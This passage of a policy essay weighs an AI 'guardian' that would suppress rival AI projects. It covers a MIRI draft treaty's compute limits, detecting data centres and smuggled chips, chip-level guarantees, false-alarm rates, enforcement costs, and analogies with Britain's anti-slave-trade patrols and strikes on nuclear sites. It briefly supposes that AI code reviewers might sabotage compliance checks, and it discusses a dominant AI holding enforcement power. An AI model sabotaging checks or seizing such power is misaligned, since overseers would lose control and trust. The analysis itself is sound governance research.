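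*Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which adversaries are unsure whether dominance is possible, or whether the United States would achieve it or abuse it. The United States then only has to reassure them enough to make war unattractive, and the reassurance may not have to last forever if they expect to catch up. These doubts would help the builders of a guardian less, because their plan depends on dominance that is achievable and that rivals cannot outlast.

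## Finding and stopping rival AI projects

A guardian that came to power without a war would still have to find every project that could produce a rival and stop each one in time. Chips, data centres and large training runs are the most visible signs of such a project. Research that makes training cheaper is much harder to see, and a stolen or published model may leave no physical trace.

### A draft treaty with numbers

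*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most concrete plan for finding and stopping AI projects. Its draft treaty, written by MIRI researchers who want nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. A superintelligent guardian would itself violate the treaty, but it would have to detect the same activities, so the draft gives a good idea of what enforcement involves.

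The draft limits training by counting arithmetic operations. It bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval and may use only methods from an approved list. It also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest runs above 10^26. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

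The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. States have 120 days to register all these clusters. The draft also restricts research into better general training methods, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. States may not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this research, though work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis remains legal.

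Under the draft, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, makes the main decisions by consensus. Below it, a technical body runs the monitoring, and its director can change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request. However, the Council has to agree on each inspection, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's own intelligence services.

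### What an enforcer could see

Large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates, which assume efficient use of the chips.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult |
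| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. Anything smaller would be very hard to find, but it would take years to break the main limit.

An enforcer can find large AI data centres by their electricity use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, enough for some 7,700 H100s. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat. The enforcer might still have to inspect aluminium smelters and other heavy users of power in case they hide a data centre. This method will also become less effective, because the computing that chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. In five years, a hidden site could do the same work on a tenth of the electricity.

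Outsiders can already find many data centres. Epoch AI maps them using satellite images, permits and company announcements. But it warns in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it.

New chips are easier to track than chips already sold. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. An enforcer could therefore track chips from the factory. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers this much more feasible than recovering chips already in circulation, whose spread may be practically irreversible.

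Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it is doing. Training a model currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three could begin fairly soon. Projects could probably evade the technical methods until researchers had done much more development and testing.

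Research is harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of two leading models, which found that developers had used the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100s to produce about half of the innovations behind them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. It helps the enforcer that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need more chips. It also helps that perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, few enough to keep in touch with. Neither fact will help much if AI systems take over most AI research, because these systems are easy to copy and some could run on a home computer.

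A finished model may be the hardest thing to control. Barnett notes that a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly published models are about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has a method to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Once a dangerous model escaped, an enforcer would have to monitor the use of small clusters everywhere, which is why both Barnett and the draft treaty concentrate on preventing anyone from building one.

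### Guarantees built into chips

Building monitoring into the hardware can reduce the need for inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025, Part III) describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a security processor attached to an AI chip can make verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. The processor could refuse forbidden work, and a protective enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it.

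Rival states would have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could contribute its own security processor, so that the device locks if the two processors disagree. If a guardian imposed its own design instead, other states would reasonably suspect a back door and have more reason to make their own chips in secret.

Inspectors would also test finished devices. If they test one in a thousand, and a cheater has slipped in a thousand compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With ten compromised devices, the chance is about 1 percent. Testing therefore protects reasonably well against secret training, which requires many chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, which may require only one compromised device.

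Scher and colleagues expect adequate devices to take two to five years to develop, plus time to replace or refit existing chips. Until then, they think physical access for inspectors is the only reliable option.

### Why the task keeps growing

A limit on training compute blocks a capability only while that capability requires more compute than the limit allows, and better algorithms and data keep reducing the requirement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) provides the newest estimate, which pools several earlier measurements. One of them uses the falling prices of openly available models, corrected for cheaper hardware, and shows a 3.2-fold fall each year, with a 90 percent interval from about 1.5 to 6.8. Another shows that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year, though its data end in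 2023.

Threefold is a fairly cautious assumption, since other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a sixfold yearly fall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI's includes the later stages of training, which the narrower measures mostly leave out.

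Suppose a guardian bans training runs above 10^26 operations because it considers the resulting models dangerous. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after five years the same capability takes 10^26 / 3^5 operations, and the guardian must lower its limit to about 4 × 10^23. At the speeds assumed in the draft treaty, a hundred-day run at the original limit takes about 12,000 H100s, which would have cost about $365 million in 2025. A run at the new limit takes 48, which would have cost $1.5 million in 2025. If performance per dollar also keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the same computing power would cost about $200,000 after five years.

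Nobody has counted the owners of chips, so the number of extra actors is a guess. A fixed stock of chips could support 243 times as many projects at once. The largest known data centre, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, could support about 130 projects at the old limit and 31,000 at the new one. If the number of owners rises in inverse proportion to cluster size, much as small firms outnumber large ones, fifty capable actors would become about 12,000, including many university departments and start-ups and some wealthy individuals.

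The result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Limit needed after five years | H100s for a hundred-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 × 10^24 | 365 |
| Threefold | 4 × 10^23 | 48 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2 |
| Tenfold | 10^21 | Less than 1 |

These figures may overstate how much small projects gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that pattern holds, someone with 48 chips gets much less from better algorithms than someone with 12,000, and the limit could fall more slowly. However, the finding extrapolates from experiments far smaller than real training runs and leaves out improvements in data.

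The guardian could also lower the limit more slowly if it suppressed research. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort on the most capable models to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the limit in the example would have to drop only to about 6 × 10^25 after five years. The draft treaty bans research as well as large training runs because a compute limit alone would work only temporarily, though its drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

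### False alarms and missed projects

No detection method is perfect, and when forbidden projects are rare, even an accurate one produces mostly false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that international nuclear safeguards aim to detect about 90 percent of significant diversions of material. Suppose a guardian detects 90 percent of forbidden projects and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites. If it checks 10,000 sites, ten of which hide a forbidden project, it would flag about nine of those ten and about 100 innocent sites.

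| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden project | 9 | 1 |
| Innocent site | about 100 | about 9,890 |

Only about one alarm in twelve is real. A guardian that used force at every alarm would attack about a hundred innocent sites and still miss a project. With a 90 percent chance of detecting each project, the chance of catching all ten is only about 35 percent (0.9^10), which matters if missing even one could be catastrophic.

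A second, independent check of the same accuracy on every flagged site would cut the false alarms from about a hundred to one. But it would also wrongly clear about one of the nine real projects, leaving two of the ten undetected. The guardian can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, or it can gather better evidence, usually through more intrusive inspection. Falling compute requirements make detection harder because more sites could host a project. If the guardian had to check a million sites for the same ten projects, the first check would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

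Both errors occurred in Iraq. International inspectors missed much of its secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, largely because they believed that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but they found no active ones. A guardian might judge evidence better than those governments did, but a mistaken strike on a nuclear power could start the war the guardian's builders hoped to avoid.

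### From sanctions to force

After a violation, the draft treaty lets the Council demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions. States can restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publicly explain its targets and the conditions for stopping. A state may leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it has to give up its large clusters and remains subject to force.

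A state may act alone on credible evidence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, it could hardly condemn an action by one of its two members. To everyone else, the arrangement would look much like a guardian controlled by two states.

Disabling chips remotely is less violent than bombing them, and under the draft, the Council could do so when it cannot verify compliance. In one version, every chip would need regular approval to keep working. The same power could shut down the AI systems of a hospital or an entire economy, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that several parties approve any such action. That safeguard suits a treaty between rivals, but it would apply to a guardian only if the guardian's builders had insisted on it.

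None of these steps works well against copies. Destroying a data centre ends a training run but does not recover a model that someone has already taken elsewhere.

### The record of American chip controls

The closest real test of denying AI hardware to a rival began in October 2022, when the United States barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that met the rules, and a year later the government extended the rules to cover those too. It added advanced memory chips to the restrictions in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to most countries.

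The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect. In April it had blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, but within months it agreed to allow them again. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Business lobbying and changes of government helped produce these reversals, and a state that held a guardian would face the same pressures, though a guardian without a holder would not.

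American export controls on advanced chips have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and Chinese models still trail the American leaders by only months. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, and Chinese companies have other ways to catch up, including copying leading models. The controls may have given the United States a useful advantage, but a guardian would need to stop rivals completely.

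Chip smuggling is the clearest warning that rival projects could be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. This wide range shows how little outsiders know. Even 100,000 of these chips, if assembled in one place, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Smuggled chips usually lack the sales records that an enforcer would use to trace them.

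The United States also has leverage through data centres abroad. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data centre projects outside the country and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. The government could order those operators to refuse certain customers. This would have little effect on a determined rival state with its own data centres, though it might stop smaller actors who have to rent.

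### Could a very capable guardian monitor cheaply?

Supporters of a guardian can reply that these difficulties are specific to human agencies. A very capable AI would have no shortage of inspectors, and could read every satellite image and check code faster than any government. It might discover cheap training methods before anyone else and so know what to look for. Its inspections could also be more private than human ones. Scher describes AI reviewers that would read all of a laboratory's code and report only violations, so that no human inspector saw its trade secrets.

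This is a good answer to the claim that analysis would cost too much, but it does not solve the problem of access. However clever the guardian is, it cannot examine an experiment on a private machine unless it can observe that machine or the people using it. Scher also warns that developers might trick the AI reviewers, or that the reviewers might sabotage the checks.

Access would reduce privacy. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible methods includes search warrants, undercover operations, lie detection and monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Scher regards some as possibly undesirable. Several have precedents, such as the government inspectors who have been resident at American nuclear plants since 1978. Applying such methods to a few thousand specialists would be a serious but limited intrusion. But as compute requirements fell, the guardian would have to watch more of the millions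 of people with basic technical knowledge of AI.

Scientists would also lose some freedom to choose what they study and publish what they find. The closest precedent is a 1946 American law that treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this doctrine violates free speech. Dangerous AI research would be harder to separate from useful research. A method that learns more from less data could improve medical diagnosis and also allow a small laboratory to build a dangerous model. Someone would have to decide which use mattered more, and each decision could widen the guardian's mandate.

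Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty's monitoring powers, but argue that the current race is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Supporters of a guardian cannot easily use this argument, since a guardian that someone controls would concentrate power in much the same way. Scher and colleagues also consider monitoring ordinary people's computers morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible. If compute requirements fell sixfold a year, a guardian that started with a limit of 10^26 operations would have to monitor those computers within about five years or stop enforcing its ban.

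## What enforcement costs and who pays

Monitoring on that scale, including inspectors and satellites, would be expensive. A ban would also deprive people of whatever the forbidden AI could have done for them, and this loss may be larger than the expense of monitoring. Budgets don't include these lost benefits, and the people who lose them may not be the people who pay for enforcement.

### Paying alone, taxing others or sharing the cost

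Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory mixes Kindleberger's benevolent hegemon, which pays for a public good alone, with a coercive one, which makes smaller states contribute. In the sea-lane example, a benevolent hegemon that receives a fifth of the benefit pays the whole cost of 10 and gains 10 net, while the others receive 80 without paying. A coercive hegemon could charge the others the full 10 and still leave them 70 better off than with no order. But a hegemon strong enough to collect 10 could probably collect 60, and the others would still have some reason to accept it.

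Snidal also questioned the assumption that states cannot act together without a hegemon. His formal models show that after a hegemon declines, states may even be better off as a whole, and divide the gains more fairly, than at the height of its power. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) thought his defence of this conclusion was ill-founded, but they built another model that supports it.

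The few states that control the supply of advanced chips could easily share the cost of policing AI, including inspections, and MIRI's draft treaty already puts the United States and China jointly in charge. Getting those states to obey the ban themselves is harder. A state that stops contributing to sea patrols saves little more than its contribution, but one that secretly breaks an AI ban might gain a lead over all the others. They would therefore have to watch each other far more closely than states that only share costs.

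Both versions of the theory also assume that the good is public. Protection from catastrophic AI is public because it reaches everyone, but any advanced AI that the guardian's holder keeps for its own use is not. A guardian could therefore resemble Snidal's coercive hegemon even if it collected no money, because others would contribute by going without that AI.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

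Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best historical case of one power suppressing an activity worldwide. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies, which depended on slave labour, grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade to British subjects in 1807, and Britain then tried for sixty years to make everyone else stop.

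Kaufmann and Pape estimate what this cost British society at home, as a yearly average from 1808 to 1867:

| Source of loss | Percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
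| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.78 |

Policing made up less than 3 percent of the total. In an economy the size of today's United States, about $30 trillion, the same shares would be roughly $15 billion a year for policing and $530 billion in total.

The article lists these losses without showing how it calculated each one. Policing and compensation were actual spending. Parliament voted the slave owners £20 million in 1833, which Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts at about 5 percent of a year's GDP. Spread over sixty years, that fits the 0.09 percent in the table. The other rows are much less certain because they depend on a guess about what Britons would have earned and paid if their country had kept trading slaves. The rows also add up to 1.95, while the stated total is 1.78. The difference equals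 the figure for exports to West Africa, so the total probably counts those exports as part of the lost slave trade. The main result holds despite these problems, since losses half as large as estimated would still be about sixteen times the cost of policing.

About 5,000 British people also died, mostly of disease on the West African coast. Kaufmann and Pape compare this to 55,000 deaths in a country the size of the United States in 1999.

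### What the patrols achieved

Policing was cheap partly because Britain did too little of it to stop the slave trade. International law did not allow the Royal Navy to search foreign ships in peacetime, so Britain needed each government's permission. It used threats, cash payments and moral persuasion to secure treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands in 1817. Jenny Martinez recounts in Boston Review that these treaties let each side search the other's ships and set up courts with a judge from each country. The courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people.

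Slave traders responded by switching to French or American flags when Spanish or Portuguese ones became risky, because France and the United States would not accept effective searches. From 1811 to 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic every decade. Marginal Revolution, summarising archival research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people but were at best modestly successful. The Maritime Executive estimates that traders shipped 3.2 million people over the whole period, so the patrols rescued about one in twenty.

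Even this modest result took more than 14 percent of the navy's ships at the campaign's peak around 1850, by Gwee and Tan's count. The campaign used a tiny share of national income but a large share of the fleet, and senior admirals complained that the African squadron took ships from more important work. A guardian that has to stop every dangerous project should expect to spend more than Britain did.

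The campaign also damaged Britain's relations with other powers, which often suspected that it was really trying to control the seas. France had agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but public anger at British seizures of French ships forced it to suspend the agreement in 1845. Britain had war scares with the United States in 1841 and with Spain in 1853. Kaufmann and Pape also link the campaign to the Crimean War, arguing that the quarrel with France pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia, which made the Tsar too confident that Britain would not oppose him. This link is indirect, and it would be rash to blame the whole war on the campaign. Foreign governments distrusted Britain even though it had given up more than any of them, and they would have more reason to distrust a holder that gave up nothing.

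British shoppers also undermined the campaign. Until 1846, import duties favoured sugar from Britain's colonies, which cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Parliament then began to equalise the duties, and cheaper slave-grown sugar came in. Absell's *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* finds considerable gains for British consumers. Demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest level ever. A guardian's holder could face the same problem if its citizens bought cheap services from forbidden AI abroad.

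### How the trade finally ended

Britain got its main results against the slave trade by forcing other governments to act in their own ports. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and within three years Portugal signed a stricter treaty. Parliament passed a similar law against Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil gave in within months, and by 1853 its slave imports had fallen almost to zero.

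France freed its colonial slaves in 1848 for its own reasons. The United States agreed to mutual ship searches only in 1862, during its civil war, which left slave traders with no flag that would protect them from being searched. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867.

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade. Gwee and Tan give most weight to Brazil's own law of 1850, although British pressure helped bring it about. These accounts are reasonably compatible if threatening governments did more than hunting ships. Martinez adds that attitudes within Brazil had changed and that its leaders disliked being the last state outside the treaty system, so force alone was probably not enough.

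Britain coerced Portugal and Brazil, which were much weaker, into ending their slave trades. But when the United States objected to British searches of American ships in 1841 and again in 1858, Britain backed down. A guardian would have to enforce its ban on rival AI projects against the strongest states too.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to domestic politics. The movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God would punish the nation for slavery. After 1832 they made up about a fifth of the electorate, and the gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither dared abandon the campaign. A holder that answers to voters would need a similarly stubborn group at home. Fear of AI could create such a group, but a guardian that worked well would prevent the accidents that keep people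 afraid.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A copied AI model would be harder to intercept than a slave ship, which was large, crossed an ocean and needed harbours at both ends. Britain's enforcement was also worthwhile even while most ships got through, because every captured ship meant freedom for some people. A guardian that stopped most rival AI projects could still miss the one that causes the catastrophe.

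The two cases differ even more morally. Most of the income that Britain gave up came from treating people as property, and hardly anyone would now say it had a right to that income. The table also leaves out what Africans gained when the slave trade shrank. A forbidden AI system might have found a treatment for a disease, and the patients who go without it have done nothing wrong. Supporters of an AI ban therefore have to justify the loss of such benefits.

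### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are a closer match in one respect, because states run them and hide them behind peaceful uses. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when their foreign policy interests diverged, or when the target was highly autocratic. States have used force selectively, mostly against their enemies. The holder of a guardian might do the same, attacking its rivals' AI projects but only issuing warnings to its allies.

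Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the best-known attack on a nuclear facility. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that it triggered a new, secret weapons programme, and that a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Iraq never replaced the reactor, so the raid closed one route to a weapon. But if she is right, it also made later enforcement more difficult, because it persuaded Iraq's leaders to try harder and to hide their work, and inspectors then missed much of the programme.

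The latest evidence comes from Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States bombed for twelve days in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at the time, fairly close to weapons grade, according to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has warned that the enriched uranium it can no longer verify would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, Shafaq News reports.

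Because of the strikes, inspectors also lost their access. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iranian lawmakers voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, but the two sides reached a new agreement in September (UN News, 2025). In November the agency's board voted nineteen to three, with twelve abstentions, to demand full compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran then declared the September agreement over.

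A second war began in February 2026, and destroying Iran's nuclear programme was again one of its main aims. In June, Reuters (2026) reported that the IAEA's latest findings differed very little from those just before the war. By November, the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

Iran lost its known enrichment plants in the strikes, which must have slowed it down, but it is hard to judge how much without inspectors on the ground. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) wants the IAEA to report more on the recovery of equipment and uranium from the bombed sites, which suggests that outsiders are unsure how much survived. A guardian that bombed a data centre could face the same uncertainty. The building would be gone, but copies of the model might be anywhere, and a state that had just been bombed would be unlikely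 to admit inspectors.

### How large the forgone benefits could be

Britain gave up income from a few industries, but a ban on advanced AI could affect almost every industry, and its costs might grow every year. Suppose advanced AI would have raised economic growth from 2 to 3 percent a year. After two years of a ban, people would be missing out on about 2 percent of their income, more than the yearly burden that Kaufmann and Pape estimate for Britain. After thirty years, they would have been about a third richer without the ban. Even if policing took a hundred times as large a share of national income as it did in Britain, the lost income would be larger after about five years.

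The extra percentage point is invented. The true figure could be far higher or close to zero, depending partly on what the guardian forbids. A gatekeeper that prevents only a second superintelligence might leave most useful AI alone. MIRI's draft treaty would block much more of it, because the treaty limits training compute to less than DeepSeek-R1 required. Each time better algorithms force the guardian to lower its limit, policing becomes more expensive and the ban rules out more useful systems.

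Supporters of a guardian can reply that a benefit is forgone only if people would have lived to enjoy it. This reply is strong for anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI would probably kill everyone. At lower risks, its strength depends on how much one values survival. If only income mattered, a world a third richer would be worth a 25 percent chance of losing everything. Almost nobody would accept that gamble, so comparing incomes understates the case for a ban. However, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be much harder to weigh against thirty years of lost medical progress, because people would also die for lack of treatments.

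### Who would go without

Britain gave up the slave trade before it policed other countries, and it bore most of the losses itself. Its colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar before the ban but only 15 percent by 1850, because slave-owning competitors had expanded. The holder of an AI guardian would probably be in the opposite position, because it would pay for the policing but keep its advanced AI while its competitors fell behind. The rest of the world would share the protection from catastrophe but bear nearly all of the losses from forgoing advanced AI.

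This arrangement would also distort the holder's judgement about how much to forbid. Suppose widening the ban would make the world slightly safer, a benefit worth 5, but prevent uses of AI worth 10, and the holder's country accounts for a fifth of both. If the holder has to obey the wider ban, it gains 1 and loses 2, so it doesn't widen the ban. If it is exempt, it gains 1 and loses nothing, so it widens the ban, and everyone else gains 4 and loses 8. This can happen even if the holder is neither greedy nor dishonest. If it can also charge other countries for access to its AI, it has a commercial reason to widen the ban further.

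Some exemption from the limits a guardian enforces may be unavoidable, since it is itself an advanced AI and might need to stay more capable than the systems it is looking for. The holder could promise to use the exemption only for enforcement, but other states would need a way to verify this. States without nuclear weapons have lived with a similar inequality for decades, in return for promises from those that have them.

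If nobody controlled the guardian, it would not favour one country, but people would still lose the benefits of the projects it suppressed. Goertzel's Nanny has a duty to help end disease and scarcity, so it might return many of those benefits, and perhaps distribute them more evenly than markets would. That depends on the Nanny being capable enough to replace thousands of competing projects and faithful to its goals.

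Compensation could shift some of the burden, but Britain's abolition of slavery is a discouraging example. Parliament paid the slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, largely because its upper-class members did not want to set a precedent against private property. Under an AI ban, chip owners and AI companies would have lawyers and could show exactly what they had lost, but patients who might have been cured by a banned system could not prove that they had lost anything.

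## How challengers catch up, combine and resist

States that lose from an AI ban have reason to resist it, especially if the enforcer keeps its own advanced AI. Since the end of the Cold War, international relations scholars have debated whether a single dominant power provokes such resistance or makes it pointless. They call this resistance balancing, in which weaker states arm themselves or ally with each other until they can check the strongest.

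### Does dominance provoke opposition?

Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that a unipolar world, with a single great power, is the least durable kind. A dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. However moderately it behaves, weaker states worry about what it will do later, so they try to restore the balance of power, as Europe did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Waltz admitted that his theory could not predict when this would happen.

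Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that American dominance was durable and peaceful. He thought that once the strongest state's lead passes a certain threshold, balancing against it demands so much that no state seriously attempts it, and weaker states do better by siding with the leader. He saw the main danger as the United States losing interest in leading.

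For a long time, Wohlforth looked right. In 2006 Layne, who like Waltz had expected new great powers to emerge soon, gave three reasons why they had been wrong. Second-rank powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. The likely challengers (Russia, China, Germany and Japan) all had problems at home. And it is harder to balance against an existing hegemon than a rising one. Only the last reason applies to hegemons in general. Russia's weakness in the 1990s was good luck for the United States, and a guardian could not count on similar luck.

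The American lead has since narrowed. Toft judged in 2025 that unipolarity was eroding. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth still maintain that China is not a true peer, which a reply from the Cato Institute disputes. Even if Brooks and Wohlforth are right, the United States has led for only about 35 years, whereas Goertzel's Nanny is supposed to last 200 years and Tegmark's gatekeeper forever.

### Wars with defiant weaker states

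A dominant power can be secure and still fight often. Monteiro pointed out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011. A small state that quarrels with one of several great powers can usually find protection from another, but when there is only one great power, it has no protector. Since it can't be sure that the dominant power will leave it alone, it may arm itself, and the dominant power may attack to prevent this. Monteiro thinks such wars are likely even if the dominant power only wants to keep things as they are.

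His figures are in "great power years", one for every great power in each calendar year. The table's last row gives the number of wars recalculated by calendar year.

| | 1816–1945: several great powers | 1946–1989: two | 1990–2011: one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| New wars per 100 great power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| New wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

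The figures show that the dominant state fought much more than earlier great powers did, but not that great powers started more wars overall, because the period before 1945 was worse by calendar year. The unipolar column depends on a single country over a short period, and the war in Afghanistan accounts for 11 of its 13 years. Monteiro says the period is too short to test his theory. Terhalle (2011) replied in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?* that unipolarity is more peaceful than Monteiro claims and that Monteiro neglects domestic politics.

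Monteiro's reasoning fits a guardian better than his statistics do. A guardian's job is to keep the distribution of power in AI from changing. If a small state feared the guardian, it would have no protector, and starting its own AI project would invite an attack. Monteiro counts nuclear-armed states as able to deter even the dominant power, so a guardian might end up fighting weak states while more capable projects continued in nuclear-armed ones. His theory stops applying once one state can control how all the others behave abroad. A fully established guardian might have that much control, but it would probably have to go through a period without it first.

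In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro adds that a dominant power can stay dominant longer if it accommodates its rivals' economic growth. A guardian that suppresses rival AI projects would find this difficult if AI becomes one of the main sources of growth.

### Power transition theory

In A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler's power transition theory, war becomes likely when a challenger nears parity with the dominant state and is dissatisfied with that state's rules. A large gap keeps the peace because the weaker side cannot win and the stronger has no need to fight. A satisfied challenger can overtake peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain. The theory suggests that a guardian could keep the peace by keeping every rival far behind. But a ban on advanced AI would create many dissatisfied states, so it would be dangerous if one of them came close to catching up.

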